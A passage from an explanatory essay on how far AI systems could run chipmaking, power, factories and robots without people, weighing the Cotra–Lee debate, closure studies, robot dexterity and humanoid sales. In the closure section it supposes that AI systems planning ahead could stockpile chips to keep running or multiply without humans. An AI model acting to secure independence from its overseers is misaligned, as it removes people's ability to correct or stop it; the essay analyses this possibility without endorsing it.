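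The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. That is too much to run by hand, so a central system coordinates TSMC's six largest sites, and vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC said it used AI to schedule work, tune equipment, control processes, diagnose faults and inspect products, so that engineers could concentrate on problems.

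The automatic transport system that replaced people carrying wafers still needs people to maintain and fix it. In March 2026 TSMC (2026) advertised for technicians to maintain the system and be the first to respond when it goes wrong. The job involves climbing, lifting heavy objects and working in confined spaces, on 12-hour shifts that rotate between day and night. Applicants need a high-school education but no experience.

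TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* also describes a shortage of fab workers. Many of TSMC's employees design processes or deal with customers, and machines that only had to keep making one existing product could do without them.

The industry wants to go further. The organisers of the trade show SEMICON Taiwan talk of moving from automation to "autonomy", with robots working alongside AI, and DIGITIMES's *The 'Lights-Out' Factory* describes suppliers promoting chip plants that run around the clock without staff. These are the hopes of companies with equipment to sell, so TSMC's job advertisement is better evidence of what a leading fab needs now.

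### Packaging, power and cooling

A finished processor has to be packaged before it can be used. Packaging plants mount it next to stacks of memory chips, usually from a different company, on a base with very fine wiring, then seal and test the result. Machines place the chips because people can't do it accurately enough. Assembling the computers is less automated. One of Nvidia's large AI racks weighs more than a tonne and contains over 5,000 copper cables, and people do much of the final assembly and testing.

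Building a large data centre takes thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers. Running it takes far fewer, partly because software can work around broken equipment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days in which Meta trained an AI model on 16,384 processors. Training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest.

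Software can move work away from a dead processor, but an AI population without people would still need a way to replace it. Without replacements, the number of working processors would keep shrinking.

Supplying electricity also takes a mix of automated and manual work. Computers balance supply and demand on the grid from second to second, and operators run many wind farms and dams remotely. But an American nuclear plant typically employs several hundred people and brings in hundreds more to refuel. After a storm, utilities send crews to repair the lines. Workers still wind the coils of large transformers mostly by hand, because few are made and each order is different. Buyers often wait two years or more for one.

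Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The newest racks produce too much heat for air cooling, so pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the processors. In 2018, Google began letting an AI system directly control the cooling in some of its data centres. The system could change pump speeds but couldn't make physical repairs such as fixing a leak, and human operators could take over from it.

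### Factories without staff

Engineers have long wanted to run factories without people. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a 1970s Japanese government study of a metalworking plant where ten people would do the work of about 750. The plant's planners openly hoped that it would one day reproduce itself. Freitas and Zachary also reported that the company FANUC was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with only 100 staff.

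By the early 2000s, FANUC could leave robots building robots for up to 30 days without supervision. But the motors, bearings and electronics came from elsewhere, and people returned to restock the plant, take away the products and repair whatever had broken.

In most of the stages above, machines do the work that repeats thousands of times, while people install equipment, repair it and handle the exceptions. The share of routine work a factory has automated is therefore a poor guide to how long it would run by itself. A better measure would be the average time before a person has to intervene, but nobody publishes this for the whole production chain.

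### Von Neumann's machine

There are two common-sense objections to the idea that a machine can build a copy of itself. One is that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The other is that a machine tool is usually more complicated than what it makes, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

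The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the late 1940s. His design, as set out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives
- a copier, B, which duplicates blueprints without interpreting them
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn
- a blueprint of A, B and C together

The controller first has B copy the blueprint. It then has A build a new A, B and C by following the blueprint, and attaches the copy to the new machine. The result is a complete duplicate that can repeat the process. This avoids the infinite regress because the blueprint doesn't have to describe itself. The machine uses it twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Living cells turned out to use DNA in much the same way.

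A change to a blueprint changes the machine built from it and is passed on to that machine's descendants, so later machines needn't be simpler than earlier ones. Von Neumann thought there was a minimum complexity, probably millions of simple parts, below which machines could only make something simpler than themselves.

Von Neumann's proof removed the logical objections to machines reproducing themselves but left most of the engineering problems unsolved. He imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of finished parts, which it only had to identify and join together, and he ignored energy at first. He knew that he had not explained how the parts would be made, and that this might be the more important half of the problem.

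How hard self-reproduction is depends a great deal on what counts as a part. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that reproduces, in a sense, by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Actual demonstrations have also relied, to some degree, on parts that were already complex. In a 2005 Nature report by Victor Zykov and colleagues, cited in Gershenfeld's *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, small robots assembled copies of themselves from cubes that already contained the motors and electronics.

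### Closure and the lunar factory

A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can make without outside supply. A 1980 NASA summer study, whose report was edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, tried to work out what high closure would require. One team designed a factory for the Moon, where workers and spare parts would be very expensive to deliver.

The factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would pave a site 120 metres across by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight. Other robots would dig soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and machines would turn these into parts and then into more machines. A roof of solar cells would supply the power. The team thought the seed might be able to make its own weight in new machinery in a year, but called the design a proof of principle with only crude numbers.

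The team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information, meaning that a factory must make all its parts, supply enough power in the right form, and control the whole process. It must also make enough parts, fast enough. A factory that makes one good bearing a month doesn't have closure if its machines wear out ten. Better AI helps most directly with information. It can help with matter and energy only through better designs and control of physical equipment.

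Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a system could supply 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest would come from Earth. These "vitamin parts" included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

The last few per cent are expensive even if one looks only at chemical elements. The team's method was to ask how much soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery:

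soil needed = (share of the element in the machine) / (share in the soil × share the factory recovers)

A hypothetical machine might be 60 per cent iron, 39 per cent aluminium and 1 per cent copper. In the study, lunar soil contains 13.2 per cent iron, 6.8 per cent aluminium and 14.4 parts per million of copper, with 93 per cent recovered.

| Element | Share of machine | Soil needed per kg of machine |
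|---|---|---|
| Iron | 60% | 4.9 kg |
| Aluminium | 39% | 6.2 kg |
| Copper | 1% | about 750 kg |

The factory can extract all three from the same soil, so it needs 6.2 kilograms for 99 per cent of the machine and about 750 kilograms for the remaining 1 per cent. Engineers can avoid processing much of this soil by redesigning the machine, and the lunar team planned to do so by using aluminium wire. Their factory needed only 18 elements and 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory with the same mix of materials as American industry would have needed 84 elements and nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil.

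Earth is a much easier place to find materials, because geology has already concentrated copper and most other metals into ores. But having the right elements isn't the same as having the parts. A chip is mostly silicon, which is abundant on the Moon, and the difficulty is in arranging it. The team set aside about three tonnes of the seed for making electronics. ASML's newest lithography machine alone weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire lunar factory. (Chips from 1980 were far simpler, and an AI system might accept worse chips than today's, so this comparison is a little unfair to the team.)

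### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Suppose that an automated industrial site on Earth weighs 1,000 tonnes and can make 990 tonnes of a copy of itself. The other 10 tonnes are chips and bearings that people supply. The number of copies it can make is whichever of these is smaller:

- the tonnes of home-made parts divided by 990
- the tonnes of chips and bearings divided by 10

If the people disappear and leave 30 tonnes of chips and bearings in a warehouse, the site can build three copies. Production of new sites then stops completely, rather than falling by 1 per cent, however much steel and concrete the machines can still make.

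Parts also wear out. If the chips and bearings last five years, all four sites stop within about five years of being built, because no spares are left. If the original site doesn't copy itself and saves the 30 tonnes for repairs, it can run for 20 years, five on its first set and fifteen on the three sets in the warehouse. So a stockpile lets machines keep running for many years or multiply for a short time, but they can't do either indefinitely.

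This partly supports the people who worry about AI, because chips are light and AI systems that planned ahead could store large numbers of them. It also shows why closure by weight can mislead. A site that makes 90 per cent of its mass and lacks only pipes and girders may be much closer to independence than one that makes 99 per cent but lacks chips.

If the machines add equipment they lack, they must also make the parts for that equipment, which may take further equipment. Suppose a factory has 10,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires equipment with an average of *k* new kinds of part, each of which requires *k* more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is 10,000 / (1 − *k*), which is 20,000 kinds when *k* is 0.5 and 100,000 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the number of kinds grows without limit.

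Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list must end somewhere, because the human economy already makes all its own machines. In that sense, the world economy is a self-reproducing factory with people inside it. They left open how small such an economy could be. If machines need one as varied as today's, they would have to automate almost everything before they could sustain themselves. A few hundred factories with simpler products would be far easier to automate. In 1980, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration, but nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts.

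### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Closure concerns what a system can make. Cotra's thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy compare how much a sector would lose without its people to how much it would lose without its AI systems.

The contributions of people and AI systems can't always be measured as shares of 100 per cent, such as 40 for people and 60 for AI, because each may depend on the other. If two people pick apples from separate trees, removing either one loses about half the output, so the two losses add up to about 100 per cent. If they carry a piano upstairs together, removing either one stops the job, so the losses add up to 200 per cent. Farming today is more like carrying the piano.

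Here is how the losses might change in a chip industry, with invented figures:

| Point reached | Output lost without people | Output lost without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100% | 20% |
| Adequacy | 98% | 40% |
| Parity | 60% | 65% |
| Supremacy | −5% (output rises) | 90% |

None of the rows adds up to 100. Parity also can't come before adequacy, since AI systems can't be responsible for more than 100 per cent of output.

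AI has reached supremacy in chess. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that a person paired with a chess program can at best draw against another program, by accepting every move their own program suggests. The person adds nothing to the play but still needs food.

It would be hard to tell when AI had reached adequacy, the point where it could just barely manage without people. Cotra thinks AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they had to take over all AI research now, but she isn't certain, because no company would hand over its research as soon as the agents might be adequate. The same is true of production, because a company would lose a lot of money if it sent everyone home from a chip factory as an experiment.

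The answer also depends on the length of time considered. FANUC's plant was adequate for 30 days, counting only its own part of the work. A power station might run for hours or weeks, depending on its type and fuel. Self-sufficient AI would have to keep the entire stack running indefinitely. If machines reached supremacy in mining, chipmaking and power but nobody could replace a worn-out transformer, the stack would still eventually fail.

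### What the staff know

Lee's thought experiment in his debate with Cotra concerns closure of information. He imagines that the chip workers vanish, and he thinks restarting the fabs could take decades because thousands of people in Taiwan each know some small thing about one machine.

There's good evidence that written instructions aren't always enough. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser of that type.

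Experts sometimes don't know which details of their own process matter. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more about a decade later, engineers built a new plant and followed the old records, but the material kept coming out wrong. They eventually found that it needed an impurity that the original process had left in and a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. This supports Lee, since it took years to recover one material. But the engineers did recover it by experiment, without anyone who knew the answer.

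Cotra's two replies, that companies will train AI systems on such knowledge and that capable systems could rediscover it, have different weaknesses.

There is currently a strong financial incentive to train AI systems in the skills that new chip plants need. TSMC is building 25 plants in 2026, instead of its usual five or six a year, and still can't meet demand, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). If a shortage of skilled people is holding back new plants, an AI system with their skills would be worth a great deal.

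TSMC has also been getting its employees to register trade secrets. They registered 656,387 between 2013 and 2025, and these could become training material. But employees can only register what they notice and can describe, so the register leaves out the knowledge that Lee is worried about. Sensor records may capture some of it, because they show what an engineer changed and what happened next, even if the engineer couldn't explain why.

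Lee isn't sure that the profits are so large. He expects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people for repairs and surprises. Replacing those people would save their wages but might not make a fab much faster. TSMC's advertisement fits this fairly well. Its technicians earn an average of about 750,000 Taiwan dollars a year, or very roughly 24,000 US dollars. That isn't much compared with the cost of a machine that could climb, lift and squeeze into gaps as they do.

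The incentive is probably weaker still for obscure suppliers, a problem Clara Collier raised in the debate. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, from very broad training. If robots learn physical skills in the same way, nobody will need to develop a separate system for each supplier.

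A system that learns quickly by trial wouldn't need anyone to have foreseen the task, but physical experiments take time. If a wafer spends three months in the factory, ten experiments that each depend on the previous result take two and a half years. The system could shorten this, perhaps a lot, by running many wafers in parallel and measuring them partway through. But it would have to get the whole production chain working before its existing chips wore out, and some failures would break equipment it couldn't yet replace.

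Lee's thought experiment may also be too harsh, since it removes all the experts at once. If AI systems first work alongside people for years, they could gradually learn much of what the experts know, as new employees do. TSMC sent experienced workers from Taiwan to help start its Arizona plant and trained American staff in Taiwan. The plant reached production about four years after construction began.

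Several kinds of evidence could distinguish between these views:

- If fabs go much longer between human interventions, while their output and range of products hold steady, AI systems are picking up the skills that matter.
- If AI systems can fix familiar machines but fail on models that weren't in their training, Cotra's answer about profitable training may hold while her answer about fast learning doesn't.
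- If a company can start a new plant with novices and an AI system as quickly as it can with veterans, tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than Lee thinks.
- If big chipmakers automate their plants but small suppliers of chemicals, valves and transformers don't, profit isn't enough to complete the stack.

Cotra says she would push her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She and Lee would both watch how quickly robots improve in dexterity, cost and reliability.

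The third test seems the most informative because it is closest to the thought experiment. A company could run a small version quite cheaply by giving people who have never worked in a fab an unfamiliar production line, its manuals and an AI adviser, and measuring how long they take to make good chips. This would test the knowledge separately from the robots.

### Very small machines

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without automating today's factories. She imagines highly capable systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce tiny self-reproducing machines, perhaps partly biological. AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

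Biology is an attractive route because many bacteria can already build everything they need from sugar, water and a few salts, without lithography machines, crucibles or supply ships. Some can double their numbers in 20 minutes. Bacteria show that microscopic self-reproduction is possible, and the human brain shows that living tissue can support intelligence on about 20 watts, so this route doesn't appear to violate any law of physics.

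But these examples are very far from a self-sufficient AI. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that could grow independently in the laboratory. They didn't know what 149 of the genes did. They had synthesised the genome, but had to put it into an existing cell to get it to work. In 2025 a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute used an AI model to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. This is progress in design, but the viruses need living bacteria to reproduce.

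Nobody has made a microbe that can run anything like a modern AI model. Besides reproducing, such a machine would have to compute, communicate, protect itself and obtain energy, and a large population of these machines would have to work together.

Non-biological machines that build with individual molecules are even more speculative. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Eric Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers, and that cells already have molecular machines that build proteins. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

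Lee thinks enough capable AI systems would probably find a way to make the biological route work eventually, but that it could take decades and a different kind of technology. He compares it to building a real bird. Aeroplanes are faster than birds, but engineers don't know how to make something that flies, feeds itself, heals and lands on a branch. Cotra thinks it's hard to justify giving the biological route a very low probability, because nobody knows how quickly a system much more capable than the best scientists could invent things.

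That makes the small-machine route difficult to argue about, because how remote it seems depends on whether someone expects such a system to need years of laboratory failures, as people do, or to get most designs right at the first attempt. Early attempts would still depend on the industries they were supposed to replace, since the AI systems doing the research would run on ordinary chips in a data centre with ordinary power lines, and people would probably do much of the lab work.

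## How close are robots to replacing human workers?

Robots are nowhere near replacing human workers in general. Manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of humanoid robots in 2026, far more than ever before. But many of them entertain visitors or serve as research equipment, and factories are mostly still trying them out. Experts disagree about what is holding robots back, and the answer affects how suddenly robots could start replacing workers.

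### Bad brains or bad bodies?

In her debate with Lee, Cotra leans towards the view that humanoid robots aren't very useful because of bad software for deciding how to move, rather than bad bodies. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars.

If today's robots lack only better software, a company that developed it could install it on existing robots, and thousands of them would become useful almost at once. If their hands and motors aren't good enough, engineers will have to design new robots, and factories will have to build up production again from small numbers.

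In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that hardware isn't the main thing keeping robots from replacing human workers. His best evidence is machines that people control directly. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote mechanical arms since the late 1940s. Companies that employed divers later used remote-controlled submersibles to build structures underwater, and surgeons operate through robots. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers operated by a cable, with no sense of touch. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so programmers had to specify every movement in advance.

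So fairly crude hardware can do skilled work when a person controls it. Binder expects an AI system that can do every remote job to control it equally well, since remote jobs such as engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. This inference is less certain than his historical account, because a mechanical engineer can design a gearbox without having the reflexes to assemble one.

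The hook is also slightly more capable than it sounds, because its wearer feels the cable's pull through a harness and often has a natural hand on the other side. Surgical robots are stronger evidence for Binder's view. For about two decades, surgeons used the best-known model, the da Vinci, with almost no sense of force, relying on sight.

Still, people used remote manipulators for jobs that suited the machines, so these examples don't show what share of ordinary jobs a robot's body could do. A fairly direct test would be to give skilled workers the best available robot with good controls and measure how much of their usual job they can do through it. If they can do nearly all of it, Cotra and Binder are right about the bottleneck. If they keep dropping things, robots will need better hardware as well as better AI.

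### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks that humanoid companies are wasting their money. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, makes roughly this argument:

1. Machine learning mastered speech, images and text from huge amounts of data. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to do the same for manual skill with videos of people using their hands.
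2. In each of the earlier cases, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for example, built on telephone engineers' work on which parts of a sound a listener needs.
3. Nobody has an established way to record touch, store it and play it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch, so videos leave out information that a robot would need.

His evidence for the fourth step comes partly from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one demonstration a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

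But she did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long might still be worth having if it worked all night. When a reader suggested that slow robots could be useful, Brooks replied that speed wasn't his point, because he doesn't think robots will learn the tasks at all with current methods. The demonstration also can't show how well someone with no feeling would do, because she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

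Another reader compared this to language. Machines mastered language from text alone, though sceptics had said they couldn't without experience of the things words refer to. This is a good reason not to be too sure about step 4. However, companies could train language models on a large part of everything people had ever written, and nobody has comparable data on hand movements.

Brooks's argument is most convincing against training on video alone. He praises an MIT group that mounts a robot hand with touch sensors alongside a person's hand and records what happens as the person works, and he doesn't claim that touch sensors are impossible. If this approach succeeds, it will show that the lack of touch data was a problem with both the robot's body and its brain.

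Brooks also points out that most robot hands are still either two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, or suction cups. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

In September 2025 Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he adds that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Scientific American contrasts his view with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told journalists in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia makes chips for robots and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots,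 which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

Brooks also considers walking robots unsafe. They balance with powerful motors, and when they fall their metal legs can swing hard. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so it can hit someone with at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size one. This is a serious obstacle to selling robots that work beside people, but it would hardly matter to self-sufficient AI, because no people would be left to injure. However, robots would have to become common first, and until then they will have to be sold to people.

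### Batteries, wear and repair

Lee agrees with Brooks about hands, but he is at least as worried about durability. A human body can work for decades, but he says a typical prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Batteries are probably the easiest of these problems to work around. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, says its small G1 humanoid runs for about two hours, but its competitor UBTech has shown a robot that changes its own battery in about three minutes.

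Repair is harder, and the labour it requires depends on how often a robot fails and how long each repair takes. Suppose a robot runs around the clock for a week, then needs eight hours of a technician's time. That is eight hours of repair labour for every 168 hours of robot labour, or about 5 per cent, which a business could accept. If the robot fails every eight hours instead, repairs use as much labour as the robot supplies. If such robots had to repair each other, they would spend all their working time on repairs and would still need spare parts.

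Lee's example is a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Figure had a somewhat similar experience at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The company reported in November 2025 that its robots there had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over eleven months, and that the forearm had been the part most likely to fail. The robots had run for about 1,250 hours, equal to 31 weeks of full-time work by one person. This account comes from the seller, but it is more informative than a demonstration video.

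### What robots can do now

Robots are much better at repeating a task than at coping with an unfamiliar one. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials in situations that weren't in its training data, up from 32 per cent for its predecessor. Most of these trials involved simple tasks, such as picking up or moving an object. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots running its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they sometimes failed.

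Longer chores are harder for robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated robots to do fifty household chores, using 10,000 demonstrations by people. The winners scored about 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished chores. The robots had trained on the same chores in different arrangements, so new chores would presumably have been harder. Robot models are improving quickly, so these scores will become outdated, but a factory needs a success rate much closer to 100 per cent.

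A robot's errors accumulate over the steps of a job. If a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.99 per cent per step, it does so 99 per cent of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can complete the job much more often, so recovering from errors may be as important as avoiding them.

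Sales have nevertheless grown very fast. Market researchers disagree on the exact numbers, partly because they disagree about what to count. Fortune, CGTN, TechNode, The Standard and IT Home have reported these estimates of worldwide shipments of humanoids:

| Period | Robots shipped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | over 13,000 | Fortune (2026) |
| 2025 | about 18,000 | CGTN (2026) |
| January–June 2026 | about 19,100 | TechNode (2026) |
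| January–June 2026 | over 22,000 | The Standard (2026) |
| January–September 2026 | over 38,000 | IT Home (2026) |

Nearly all of them are Chinese. Fortune reports that American firms such as Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, and that Chinese makers receive massive state support. Some of this demand may therefore depend on government policy.

Humanoid robots already cost less than many cars. Binder puts the price of the child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and says that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The 18,000 robots in CGTN's report brought in about $440 million, an average of roughly $24,000 each. But many are small. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped about 5,200 robots that year, of which only 1,300 were full-size.

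It's less clear how much work the robots do. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, but "commercial" includes many uses outside factories. According to IT Home, the research firm Counterpoint found that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at a single chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint says manufacturing and warehouse deployments are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

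Some robots do paid work moving things. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia since starting work there in mid-2024, an average of about 200 a day. In China, robots from the company Galbot fetch medicines in pharmacies, a project that has moved from trials to daily operation.

Selling humanoids can be profitable too. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Unitree's profit at 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year. Brooks was talking about using dexterous robots profitably, so this doesn't refute him. Unitree's buyers are largely researchers, teachers and software developers, who don't need a robot's work to cover its cost.

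### Waymo and Starship

Lee's pessimism comes largely from watching two kinds of robot that already work. One is the driverless taxi. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2012 he rode in an early version of the cars now run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

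Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). That would mean doubling the fleet about every six months. Even then, the fleet would be tiny compared with the more than 250 million cars and trucks in the United States.

Waymo's driverless cars appear to be very safe. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports company data covering 271 million miles without a driver. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

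Rare situations held up the software for years. Lee says that about ten years ago it handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and people tried to work out when it would reach 99.99 per cent. That meant making a hundredth as many errors, and nobody could predict how long it would take. Since then Waymo has had to raise money, fit out cars and get permission for each new area. It also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026.

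Waymo's cars still need help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed figures that California's regulator published for July to September. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. If each stop took two minutes of someone's time, only eight people working eight-hour shifts could handle a day's stops in California, where Waymo gives tens of thousands of rides a day.

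But the service might not last long without those eight people. Even if all 4,000 of Waymo's cars had been in California, each would have averaged about 90 miles a day and needed help every two or three days. With fewer cars there, each would have needed help more often. Depot staff also have to charge and maintain the cars (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Lee's other example is simpler. Starship Technologies makes a box on wheels that delivers food along pavements at about four miles an hour. After seeing it at George Mason University around 2020, Lee wrote that such robots were about to be everywhere. By October 2025 the company had more than 2,700 of them, had made over nine million deliveries, and hoped to have more than 12,000 robots by 2027. The business is successful, but most people have never come across one of its robots.

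Lee isn't sure exactly what slowed Starship, but he doubts the company was waiting for a hardware breakthrough. He suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that Starship made little profit on each delivery. Students at George Mason paid $1.99 for a delivery when the service opened. If a technician costs $30 an hour, an hour of repairs uses up the fees from fifteen deliveries.

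Neither case is a perfect guide to humanoids. A taxi can kill people at high speed, so regulators and Waymo have good reason to move slowly, while a robot in a fenced-off part of a factory can do much less harm. But a general-purpose robot would have to do thousands of things, whereas Waymo's cars only have to drive and Starship's robots only have to make deliveries.

### The last few per cent of a job

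Lee says that for most factory tasks, a company can already buy a simpler robot that does 90 per cent of the work and is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid. Someone just has to carry the box of parts over and set it down, so he expects people to keep the last few per cent of many jobs for a long time.

If a factory has 100 workers who each cost $60,000 a year, its labour costs $6 million a year. If specialised machines then do 97 per cent of the work, the three remaining workers cost $180,000 a year. They clear jams, fetch parts and notice when something smells wrong. Custom machinery that did all these odd jobs and cost $2 million would take about eleven years to pay for itself, and the factory may have changed its products by then.

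The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects would make custom machinery unnecessary, and the robots' makers could spread development costs over thousands of factories. Lee's argument therefore becomes weaker as robots need fewer changes for each new site.

Binder also replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it. If the tasks take equal amounts of labour, output could grow twenty-fold before workers ran short. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the last task by then. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because it would be taking up every worker's time.

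This is a decent answer to the claim that the last few per cent will prevent rapid growth. But it assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks, which is hard if those tasks are as scattered as Lee thinks. AI would also still not be self-sufficient.

### Why Lee watches humanoid sales

Specialised robots could become far more common without bringing full automation much closer, because companies would install each one alongside a person. A humanoid's main selling point is that it can replace the person, so Lee judges progress towards full automation by humanoid sales. If robotics advances quickly but few companies buy humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If companies use humanoids for a growing share of jobs, he can imagine that share reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so.

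Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of robots as evidence that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing.

The numbers have since risen rapidly. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 robots that year. According to Counterpoint, the largest Chinese makers had already shipped more than 30,000 by the end of September. This should move Lee somewhat towards Cotra's view, but perhaps not far, because guiding visitors round a theme park doesn't show that a robot can do a mechanic's job. Repeat orders from factories, with fewer human staff per robot each year, would be much better evidence.

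Humanoid sales may also become harder to interpret. Brooks predicts that companies will sell robots with wheels, grippers and any number of arms and still call them humanoids. Some robots sold as humanoids already have wheels. If "humanoid" comes to mean almost any robot with an arm, rising sales will be weak evidence that machines can replace people in every task.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

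Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once everyone agreed that robots had bodies as good as people's and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it has started, but said repairs were a separate problem.

If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and output doubles every year, then after *t* years they make

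10,000 × 2^*t*

robots a year. After 10 years that is 10.24 million. It passes 100 million after about 13.3 years. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Years to 10 million a year | Years to 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 30% | 26.3 | 35.1 |

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts that shipments will nearly double each year, growing by almost 95 per cent annually to exceed 510,000 in 2030. Production has already passed 10,000. If it is around 50,000 in 2026 and doubles every year, it will pass 10 million in 2034 and 100 million in 2037.

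That calculation counts every humanoid as a robot that could do a worker's job. If today's humanoids can't, even with better software, the count should start at zero, and the doubling begins when somebody builds one that can. This accounts for much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee.

It also assumes that buyers want twice as many robots every year, and that suppliers of motors, gears, magnets and batteries can keep up. The eventual numbers aren't absurd, since the world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. But the car industry took about 50 years to grow from roughly 10,000 vehicles a year in 1900 to 10 million, five times as long as it would have taken by doubling every year.

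Finally, the number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as how many are made. While production doubles every year, most robots are new, so it hardly matters if they wear out quickly. Once production levels off, the number in use settles at yearly output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. Factories making 10 million a year would sustain 150 million robots that last fifteen years, but only 20 million that last two.

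## How fast could an automated industry multiply?

A fully automated industry could probably double in size every one to two years once it was running, compared with more than twenty years for the American economy today. These estimates compare how quickly mines, power stations and factories produce goods with how much equipment they need. They assume that machines can already do every job in production, so they can't be used to predict when machines will be able to.

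### Why growth changes when workers can be manufactured

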